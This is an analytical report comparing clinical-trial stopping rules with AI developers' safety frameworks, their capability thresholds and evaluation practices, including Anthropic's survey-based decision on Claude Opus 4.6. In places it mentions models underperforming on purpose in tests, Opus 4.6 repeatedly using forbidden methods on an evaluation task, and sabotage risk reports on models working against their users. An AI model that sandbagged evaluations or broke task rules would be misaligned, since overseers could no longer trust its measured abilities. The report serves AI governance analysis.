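Other boundaries concern futility, meaning that a trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. *Standard versus double dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics in critically ill patients* sets this boundary at an estimated chance of success below 15%, checked halfway through a planned 988 patients. The boundary is non-binding, and the investigators will also consider how fast patients are joining and how much money is left. Investigators can safely keep this freedom if they calculate the boundary for success as if the futility boundary did not exist, as the designers did in an example in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for people who write trial protocols. Ignoring a futility warning then wastes time and money but cannot raise the chance of a false success.

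Some investigators doubt that any number can determine when to stop a trial. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt" that a treatment is clearly good or clearly bad, but acknowledges that such proof can't be defined precisely. As a working guide, the trial's committee looks for a difference of at least three standard errors, which chance alone would produce in about one in 370 trials. The committee must also consider whether the evidence would change how doctors treat future patients.

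Monitoring committees normally advise while someone else decides, so the SPIRIT guideline asks every protocol to state who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to end the trial. One bowel-cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, states both. It tests whether drug treatment around an operation is better than the operation alone. After the first 80 patients, the trial ends if fewer than half of those in the experimental group have had the complete operation, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the other group. A surgeon, a cancer specialist and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor, review the results and advise the steering committee. The steering committee makes the final decision, but it must tell the ethics committee if it does not follow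 all of their advice.

Under that arrangement, the steering committee can override the numbers, but it can't do so privately. The arrangement has nearly all the parts of a complete decision rule, and an AI developer could copy most of it without new science.

Even when a stopping rule works, ending a trial early can mean missing an effect that longer follow-up would have shown. PREVENT, a study of recurrent blood clots and one of the two successful trials in Kaplan and Irvin's later group, ended early because the treatment was working. It showed no effect on deaths, but Kaplan and Irvin note that it might have shown one with full follow-up.

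### Aducanumab

The history of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how people can follow a stopping rule and then reverse the conclusion they drew from it. The drug companies Biogen and Eisai ran two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. In March 2019 they stopped both because an interim analysis had met futility criteria set in advance. Patients had continued in the trials between the analysis's cut-off date and the announcement, so more data came in afterwards. In October, Biogen announced that the additional data had changed the result. Patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined about 22% less than patients on placebo, but the high dose had not helped in ENGAGE.

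The futility calculation had wrongly assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials. Biogen asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug, but in November 2020 none of the agency's outside advisers voted to accept EMERGE as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, through accelerated approval. The agency relied on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The trials' primary endpoint had instead been a score of how well patients could think and manage daily life. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would give up the drug.

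Both trials stopped, so the stopping rule was followed. But the companies set aside the inference that the drug had failed, and the FDA then based its approval on a different measure from the one the trials had been designed around. The new data deserved attention, especially since the earlier forecast of failure rested on a false assumption, but they were a much better reason to run a third trial than to approve the drug. The two trials had conflicting results, and picking the favourable one afterwards is the kind of choice that pre-registration was meant to expose.

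Because the endpoint and the futility criteria were written down before the results, everyone could at least see what had happened, and the advisers could say exactly what they objected to. An AI developer's rule could also state what kind of evidence may reopen a decision. For example, it might allow a new test to overturn an alarm, but not a new analysis of the original test.

### Plans for AI evaluations

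*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts pre-registration to AI in a six-phase protocol. In the first phase, a team writes down why it is running the evaluation, who has an interest in the answer, which system it will test and what would make the evaluation a success. It also lists its resources, its deadlines and what could go wrong, such as inconclusive results, with a contingency plan for each problem. In the second, it chooses its tests and specifies how it will analyse the scores. In the third, it draws up a project plan and files everything so far in a time-stamped repository, which can be public or open only to selected people.

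In the fourth phase the team collects data, starting with a small pilot if the method is new, and in the fifth it analyzes the data. In the sixth it draws conclusions, decides on next steps and files a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Deployment is one of those next steps, which come after the team has seen the results. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover in detail how to use the results to decide whether or where to deploy a model. They argue that too much depends on context, since a 1% error rate might be acceptable in image-labeling software and catastrophic in a self-driving car. A team could include a release rule in its statement of purpose, but PREP-Eval does not require one. The "success criteria" in the first phase mostly concern whether the evaluation will give a reliable and useful answer, so a team can meet all of them without having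 decided what it will do if the answer is bad.

One of Carro and colleagues' worked examples shows, probably by accident, why it matters when a plan was written. They apply the protocol to a finished study in which researchers looked for prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. The reconstructed plan aims to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%, and the study reached 74%. But the original researchers had not publicly registered a plan, and Carro and colleagues wrote this one when the result was already known, so a reader can't tell whether anybody had 70% in mind beforehand. The 74% figure also comes from only 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, and the true rate could be below the target.

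Barnett and Thiergart's proposal in *Declare and Justify* (2024) would have more direct consequences. Regulation would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, with reasons for believing them, and to have outside experts review both. For an existing model, the three main assumptions are that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks also can't do the dangerous thing itself, and that the testers have drawn out the model's abilities well enough. Predicting the dangers of a developer's next model requires further assumptions, for instance that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough to run a test in between.

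Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, development would stop if an evaluation showed that a model was sufficiently likely to be dangerous, or if the developer did not list its assumptions or could not justify them. They therefore specify the action in advance, even for cases where the evidence is poor, but leave the particular tests, scores and deadlines to whoever writes the regulation.

A regulator who applied this rule literally today might have to halt much of the work on the most capable models. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify their assumptions about criminals or terrorists who misuse a model, because testers can try to match what such people know and can do. But they see no current way to justify several of the assumptions about models that act on their own, which might cause harm by routes that no human would think of. Developers would also have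 a strong incentive to describe their assumptions as well supported, so the rule's strictness would depend on the outside reviewers.

Some evaluators pre-register their tests. According to Carro and colleagues, the British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested several companies' models before release, uses pre-registration to work faster while maintaining quality. They found few details about how it does this. Even a thorough plan would fix only the institute's own analysis, because the company decides whether to release the model.

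Pre-registration looks rare elsewhere. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding request for a tool to register evaluation plans, cites a check of 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by the Evaluation Cards project. The project's form has a field for pre-registration, and it was empty for every benchmark. The applicant has an interest in that number, and an empty field may only mean that nobody entered the information. Most benchmarks are also not safety tests. Still, if pre-registration were common, at least a few benchmarks should have had an entry.

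### Drug companies and AI developers

Drug companies test their own products, as AI developers do. Of the 25 later heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, 23 had some industry sponsorship or used drugs that a company had donated, and 21 of those 23 found no significant benefit. But drug trials involve more outsiders. A drug company must usually register its trial, get an ethics committee's approval, and persuade a regulator that can keep the drug off the market. Large trials often have an independent monitoring committee as well. Under a purely voluntary safety framework, an AI developer can write the plan, run the test, interpret the score and approve the release without anyone outside the company seeing the plan.

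An independent registry would be the easiest of these protections to copy. Carro and colleagues accept that somebody will need to maintain one, but do not say who should. Some plans would have to stay secret, because a detailed plan for testing whether an AI helps with biological weapons could itself be useful to people who want to make them. A developer could keep such a plan private and publish only its hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash does not reveal the plan, but changing even one word of the plan would produce a different hash, so an auditor who is later shown the plan can confirm that it is the original. However, a developer could publish hashes of five different plans and later reveal only the one that suited the result, so the registry would also have to record how many plans each developer had registered for an evaluation.

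Time is a harder problem, because a large trial takes years and its planners can spend months on the protocol. An AI developer may have a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Carro and colleagues say that their protocol is not well suited to very short timelines, and that it applies less directly to studies of how much an AI model helps people do something, which include some of the most informative tests of biological risk. A developer short of time could write the rule between launches and use it for several models in a row, so that nobody has to negotiate a pass mark in launch week.

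The biggest difference is what the people running the study hope to find. A scientist usually wants a positive result, and pre-registration guards against false positives. A developer that wants to release a model would rather its testers found nothing. That developer would benefit from the scientific habit of treating unplanned findings as tentative, because if a tester found a dangerous ability during an unplanned test, a manager could call the finding exploratory and go ahead with the launch.

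A plan for a safety evaluation should therefore set stricter conditions for accepting reassuring results than alarming ones. It should set the minimum effort testers must make before reporting that a model lacks an ability, and it should count any alarming result, planned or not. Trial committees already work this way. In *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after treatment for varicose veins, the committee may recommend stopping for futility if the results cross a boundary set in advance. If it believes the drugs are causing avoidable harm, it can act at any time, without a statistical threshold.

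## What do developers' safety frameworks say must follow from a result?

In their safety frameworks, AI developers promise what they will do when a result crosses a threshold, much as the protocol for a drug trial often states what its monitoring committee should consider when results cross a boundary. Some developers revise their frameworks several times a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version since February. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, and that was still the newest version on the company's *Frontier safety* page in late July. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company was still using version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

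OpenAI plans to change its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote on 18 August that it needed a broader approach than the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its training practices. In May 2026, it had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws, but its announcement said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026).

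The promised responses differ in how much they decide in advance. Some are definite, such as halting development. Others are conditional, usually allowing a release once certain safeguards are in place. Many are procedural, requiring a report or review but leaving its conclusion open. Biological weapons are a good test case because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have thresholds for them.

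### OpenAI

OpenAI's rule for biological weapons begins with evaluations designed to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. The company plans to use automated tests, which can keep pace with frequent releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests are working. It does not tie the threshold to a particular test or score. If a result is doubtful because the model underperformed on purpose, testers would have to find a way to draw out its real ability, or else use a cautious upper estimate of it.

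A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet its High standard, and it must also have misuse safeguards that meet that standard before it releases the model outside the company.

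The "Critical" threshold is for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could, when connected to laboratory equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In one of the most definite promises in any framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same promise applies to Critical abilities in cyberattack and AI self-improvement.

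However, OpenAI hadn't yet written the Critical standard when it made this promise, so the company decides when the halt can end. The wording also leaves doubt about how much must stop. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, so others could continue. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In the same announcement, it set out the dangers that safeguards for such a model had to cover and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A reader of the framework in July could have predicted that OpenAI would pause some of its work, but not what it would accept as grounds for resuming.

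At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

A result can trigger these responses only if it concerns one of the three abilities that OpenAI formally tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement. To be tracked, an ability must meet five criteria, one of which is that it could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Help with nuclear weapons is only a "research category", for which OpenAI says it might heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, which had its own thresholds in the first version, because it judged that persuasion did not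 fit the definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. He accepts that society must also respond to AI persuasion in other ways, but doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI's document on legal requirements does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had a dangerous ability. The main tests, called "early warning evaluations", have an alert threshold set slightly below the level of ability that the company regards as critical, to leave a buffer. The company may base the alert on test results, expert opinion or other information.

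When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on new safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold". This makes sense when the alert was too sensitive, but it also allows the company to respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. The commitment is procedural, because the company has to do little more than investigate until it has written the plan.

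A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for biological weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A lower level, introduced in version 3.1, covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. At either level, Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests how well they hold up and estimates the remaining risk. At the critical level it must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. It can then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This response is again conditional, and for biological weapons it applies only to release outside the company. Google DeepMind may keep developing the model and using it internally without these safeguards, because it considers background checks and access restrictions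 enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

The framework does not identify the governance function. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph governance section, which states that the company has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities but does not list them. The published critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the revision as an improvement overall, especially for its lower thresholds and stronger security. But it calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

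The security requirement also has exceptions. For a model at the critical biological level, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", a standard from RAND, an American research organisation, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It may proceed with less security if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The table of security levels does not show these exceptions, so on its own it could make the recommendation look like a minimum.

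### Anthropic

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its policy therefore sets thresholds for biological weapons without specifying which evaluation results would trigger them.

The lower threshold concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. For models that cross it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include filters at least as robust as its original ones, rewards for people who find ways around them, controls on which trusted customers may bypass them, and measures against theft of the model's weights. Because these protections already exist,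 outsiders can compare later ones with them, which makes this promise more informative than a promise to apply appropriate safeguards.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get dangerous help from it or steal it. Making that argument would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand attacks by highly capable states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, study the most worrying routes to such weapons and share policy recommendations with governments.

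Anthropic is open about this large difference, saying of the recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A year earlier, in the summary of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Many of the remaining commitments are procedural. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that gives its evidence, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic later departs from the safeguards it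 described, it must track and report significant changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. The company can therefore weaken a safeguard before explaining the change, although it has promised to keep its safeguards against known biological weapons at ASL-3 or above.

Anthropic still firmly promises to delay development and deployment in two cases, both involving models it calls "highly capable", meaning models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, there is strong evidence that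 every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but could not automate research. Neither applies to a close race in which one competitor has poor safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for abandoning unconditional commitments. In cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision for later.

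### When AI speeds up AI research

The three companies also have thresholds for models that speed up AI development, but their responses to similar events differ. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold combined gain. At double that rate, two years' progress would happen in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

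A model would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold if it cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to one-fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. An AI agent better than any human research scientist would also reach the threshold. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tripling the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's speed criterion.

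Google DeepMind sets its corresponding level at progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. It recommends a higher level of security at that point, and a still higher one if AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic's plans at its threshold include ambitious security research, an outside review of its Risk Report, and comprehensive logs of AI development, which it would search for threats. It promises to pause only in the two competitive situations described above. The same speed-up could therefore lead to a halt at one company, better security at another and closer monitoring at the third.

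People can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been crossed. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider its threshold crossed if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that the threshold was meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that in this case other factors would be holding the acceleration back.

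### If a rival releases a similar model

Several thresholds depend on how much more help a model gives than some baseline. OpenAI's baseline for biological help is the tools of 2021. For the higher of its two biological thresholds, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A baseline fixed in the past is useful because if developers compared each new model with whatever was already online, every dangerous release by a competitor would make the next model look less dangerous, and no model might ever cross the threshold.

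All three companies nevertheless let rivals' models affect the response. The reason is marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. If terrorists can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, keeping another model from them may do little good.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

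Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one consideration whenever it estimates the remaining risk of misuse, and has no separate procedure for them. It reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework does not require the company to tell the public when this affects a decision.

Anthropic relies more on approval and disclosure. If it decides that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected its judgement. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term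 Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which the policy does not leave the final decision to the chief executive. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, however small their share of the total.

Marginal risk can mislead even companies that calculate it correctly. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, an attacker needs only one, and the expected harm is 100 units as long as either is available. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no harm, because attackers would use the other, but withdrawing both would prevent all of it. This argument for keeping a model available is weak when the rival is still deciding and may be using the same argument, but much stronger when the rival has already published its model's weights, since nobody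 can recall them.

OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the other developer reduces this problem. If two companies both followed it, the one with weaker safeguards could not cite the other as a reason to weaken them further. But the company with stronger safeguards could still lower them most of the way to the other's level, and each company would need to know a good deal about the other's safeguards. Google DeepMind's example of a low-risk release also involves a rival with less effective safeguards, but for security Google DeepMind can settle for matching what other developers do.

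The companies' main reason for these clauses is their competitors' behaviour. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and it repeatedly weighs security against the harm to innovation. For cyberattack, it judges that the benefits of security beyond Level 2+ probably don't outweigh that harm, partly because defenders can use AI too.

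Some critics object mainly to how little the companies specify, even when competition is not a factor. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for explaining more clearly how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's "acceptable" risk and to the "strong argument" in Anthropic's promises to delay.

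The competitive argument doesn't answer that objection. It may justify refusing to pause alone, or declining to pay for security that no rival has. But a company would lose very little to its rivals by naming the person who approves a release or stating how many hours of attack its filters must withstand.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework came out in February, and xAI's Risk Management Framework came out in August. The table describes those versions, which any later revision would supersede.

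| Company | Result that counts | Promised response | Who decides | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | High: the model significantly helps with a catastrophic attack. Critical: it would "uniquely enable" one, and safeguards can't prevent that in the planned release | Definite. High: do not release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stop development | A leadership team | An ability that rivals' models also provide may not count as unique |
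| Microsoft | High or critical risk in weapons, cyberattack or AI autonomy | Conditional: release once safeguards bring the risk down to medium or low. Definite if they can't: pause | Executive officers or their delegates | The assessment considers what the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | The model crosses a critical threshold, such as enabling a non-expert to make and use a weapon reliably | Conditional: no release without appropriate safeguards | Senior leadership | For weapons, only help beyond what other public research and tools provide counts |
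| xAI | For biological weapons, the model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of forbidden questions | Unclear: the company "may utilize" its thresholds | "Risk owners" oversee particular risks | The company has not bound itself to apply the thresholds |

Meta's framework uses the plainest verbs, but the word "uniquely" limits when they apply. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic consider rivals after a model has crossed a threshold, whereas Meta considers them when deciding whether it has crossed one. A model with a catastrophic ability might therefore never be classed as critical if a competitor had released a similar one first. Meta would then have no exception to declare, because the rule would not have applied.

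xAI has something the others mostly lack, a score that an outsider could check. It measures how often the model answers forbidden questions, which says more about the safeguards than about the model's underlying ability. It is also fairly lenient. If a model answers just under 5% of such questions, and each attempt is independent, a person who asks 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is not a weapon, but determined users can ask far more than 20 questions.

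### How outsiders rate the frameworks

In its December 2025 count of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment, METR counted firm and loose conditions alike. The count also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, as METR used version 2.2. The rewritten framework would still count as having capability thresholds, but whether it would count as having halting conditions depends on how one treats promises that apply only when competitors are far behind or equally careful.

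In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the quality of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They cover only the published texts, so a company that takes more care than it promises would get no credit for it. They also depend on how demanding the criteria are, and a framework could lose many points for reasons unrelated to what happens after a test.

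Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally did not specify the level of ability at which they would pause development.

The current frameworks of the three leading developers mostly support this. Suppose a test shows that a new model gives novices substantial help with a known biological weapon. A reader can predict that OpenAI will not release it without strong safeguards against misuse, that Google DeepMind will seek internal approval based on a safety case, and that Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones. The reader can't predict from the frameworks alone what score would lead any of the developers to conclude that a model gives this much help, or how long they would delay a release if the safeguards weren't ready.

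Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic's new version could score higher or lower, because the company now discloses more of its reasoning but promises fewer definite actions. Google DeepMind has added the short section on governance and more detail about how it manages risk. The assessment still applies directly to version 2 of OpenAI's framework.

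## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed, and on what evidence?

Most capability thresholds are written in words, but most tests produce numbers, so somebody has to decide whether the numbers meet the threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". In one test, the model had made a piece of software run 427 times faster, but there is no formula for working out from a speed-up whether a model can do a job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives enough detail to follow how the company got from scores to a conclusion.

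### From a task to a signature

Testers first choose proxy tasks to stand in for the ability they care about. Anthropic's testers gave Opus 4.6 self-contained problems, such as speeding up the training of a small language model or writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. They then estimated how long an expert would need to do the same work. On one software task, they equated a fourfold speed-up with about one hour of expert effort and a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours.

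Even the format of the answers can change a finding. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had its models pick one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's makers later used a harder version, with a slightly different set of questions, that required models to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

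Elicitation can make a larger difference to how able a model looks. With Anthropic's standard supporting software, Opus 4.6 achieved a best speed-up of 190 times, well short of the 40-hour mark. With an experimental set-up, the same model achieved 427 times.

The testers then decide which attempts to count. Anthropic ran its automated research tests 30 times each and usually reported the highest score. It also took the best result from any version of the model saved during training. Both choices make the model more likely to reach a threshold, but the testers still had to decide how to treat attempts that broke the rules. In two parts of the software task, Opus 4.6 consistently used methods that the instructions had forbidden.

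Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemistry and biology tests alongside those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

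Developers decide whether a model has crossed the threshold only after all this. At Anthropic, specialist teams wrote a report on Opus 4.6's capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision. OpenAI has an advisory group, but its leadership also makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's framework does not name the deciding body.

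A few executives therefore hold the formal power to decide, but the testing staff strongly influence what those executives see. An executive who reads that a model "scored below the threshold" may not know how many choices went into the score. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, and government institutes in the United States and Britain ran their own tests, but everyone with a formal role in the decision worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

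### Showing a danger and failing to rule it out

A developer can act when the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, or whenever the evidence fails to rule this out. Six short computational biology tasks illustrate the difference. Outside partners helped Anthropic set a lower and an upper bound for these tasks. A score below the lower bound helps rule out the dangerous ability, and a score above the upper bound is a much stronger sign that the model has it. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower bound on all six.

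Suppose a model's scores fall between the two bounds. If the developer waits for proof of danger, it adds no further safeguards, and anyone who wants them has to find better evidence. If it must rule out the danger instead, it adds the safeguards unless someone finds evidence that they can be left out. When testers run out of time, the model is therefore released without extra protection only if the developer was waiting for proof of danger.

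This middle range matters more as models improve, because a model can pass every inexpensive test long before anyone shows that it can do the whole dangerous task. Until then, the choice of standard affects the outcome more than any score. Anthropic's decision to activate stronger safeguards in 2025 and OpenAI's response to Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026 both began with a danger that the company could not rule out.

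Careless elicitation can still undermine the stricter standard, because it produces low scores that appear to rule out the danger. The rule therefore has to set a minimum testing effort. It also has to specify what happens when a model scores too high for any of the tests to rule out the danger. Otherwise a company that wants to release the model can look for some other kind of evidence to rule it out.

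### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of these limits. On a set of small research projects, it scored 0.612 against a limit of 0.6, which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already passed with 0.604. Opus 4.6 stayed below the limit on a few tasks. For example, its compiler passed only 66% of the more complex checks, and the limit was 90%. Anthropic concluded that the automated tests could no longer help rule out the threshold.

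A score above a rule-out limit did not mean that the model had crossed the threshold. For the research projects, Anthropic had specified only that such a score would call for closer scrutiny, so it was free to choose what kind. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the model's tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do the job already. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that the final result was none out of 16.

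The scores Anthropic had set in advance did not settle the question, but the survey did. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no "prespecified rule-out threshold" for the survey and had broadly expected that a model with this ability would receive many positive answers across most or all departments. If the five had kept to their first answers, nearly a third of the respondents would have put the model at or near the threshold, and Anthropic had no rule for deciding whether that was too many.

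METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey with access to its questions. METR objected that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer. The survey also included a statement that it was one of the main inputs to the decision, and a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low estimate.

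METR was also concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, who might feel some pressure to change their answers. It saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered that the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

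The sample was also small. Even if all 16 had been randomly selected from staff and had clearly answered no, the share of all staff who would answer yes could still be as high as about 17%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this view largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's original risk report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic's judgement was probably right, but the evidence from public use was not available when the company decided to release the model.

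The judgement mattered less because Anthropic took much the same precautions with Opus 4.6 as if it had declared the automated-research threshold crossed. At that threshold, its policy required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and the kind of argument made in a sabotage risk report, which assesses whether a model might work against the people using it and what would stop it. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had committed to writing such a report for every more capable frontier model. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

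Anthropic said it did not want its compliance to depend on difficult, subjective assessments, and outsiders could easily check whether it had published the report. Promising a report is practical because producing one is a small burden, unlike a long pause.

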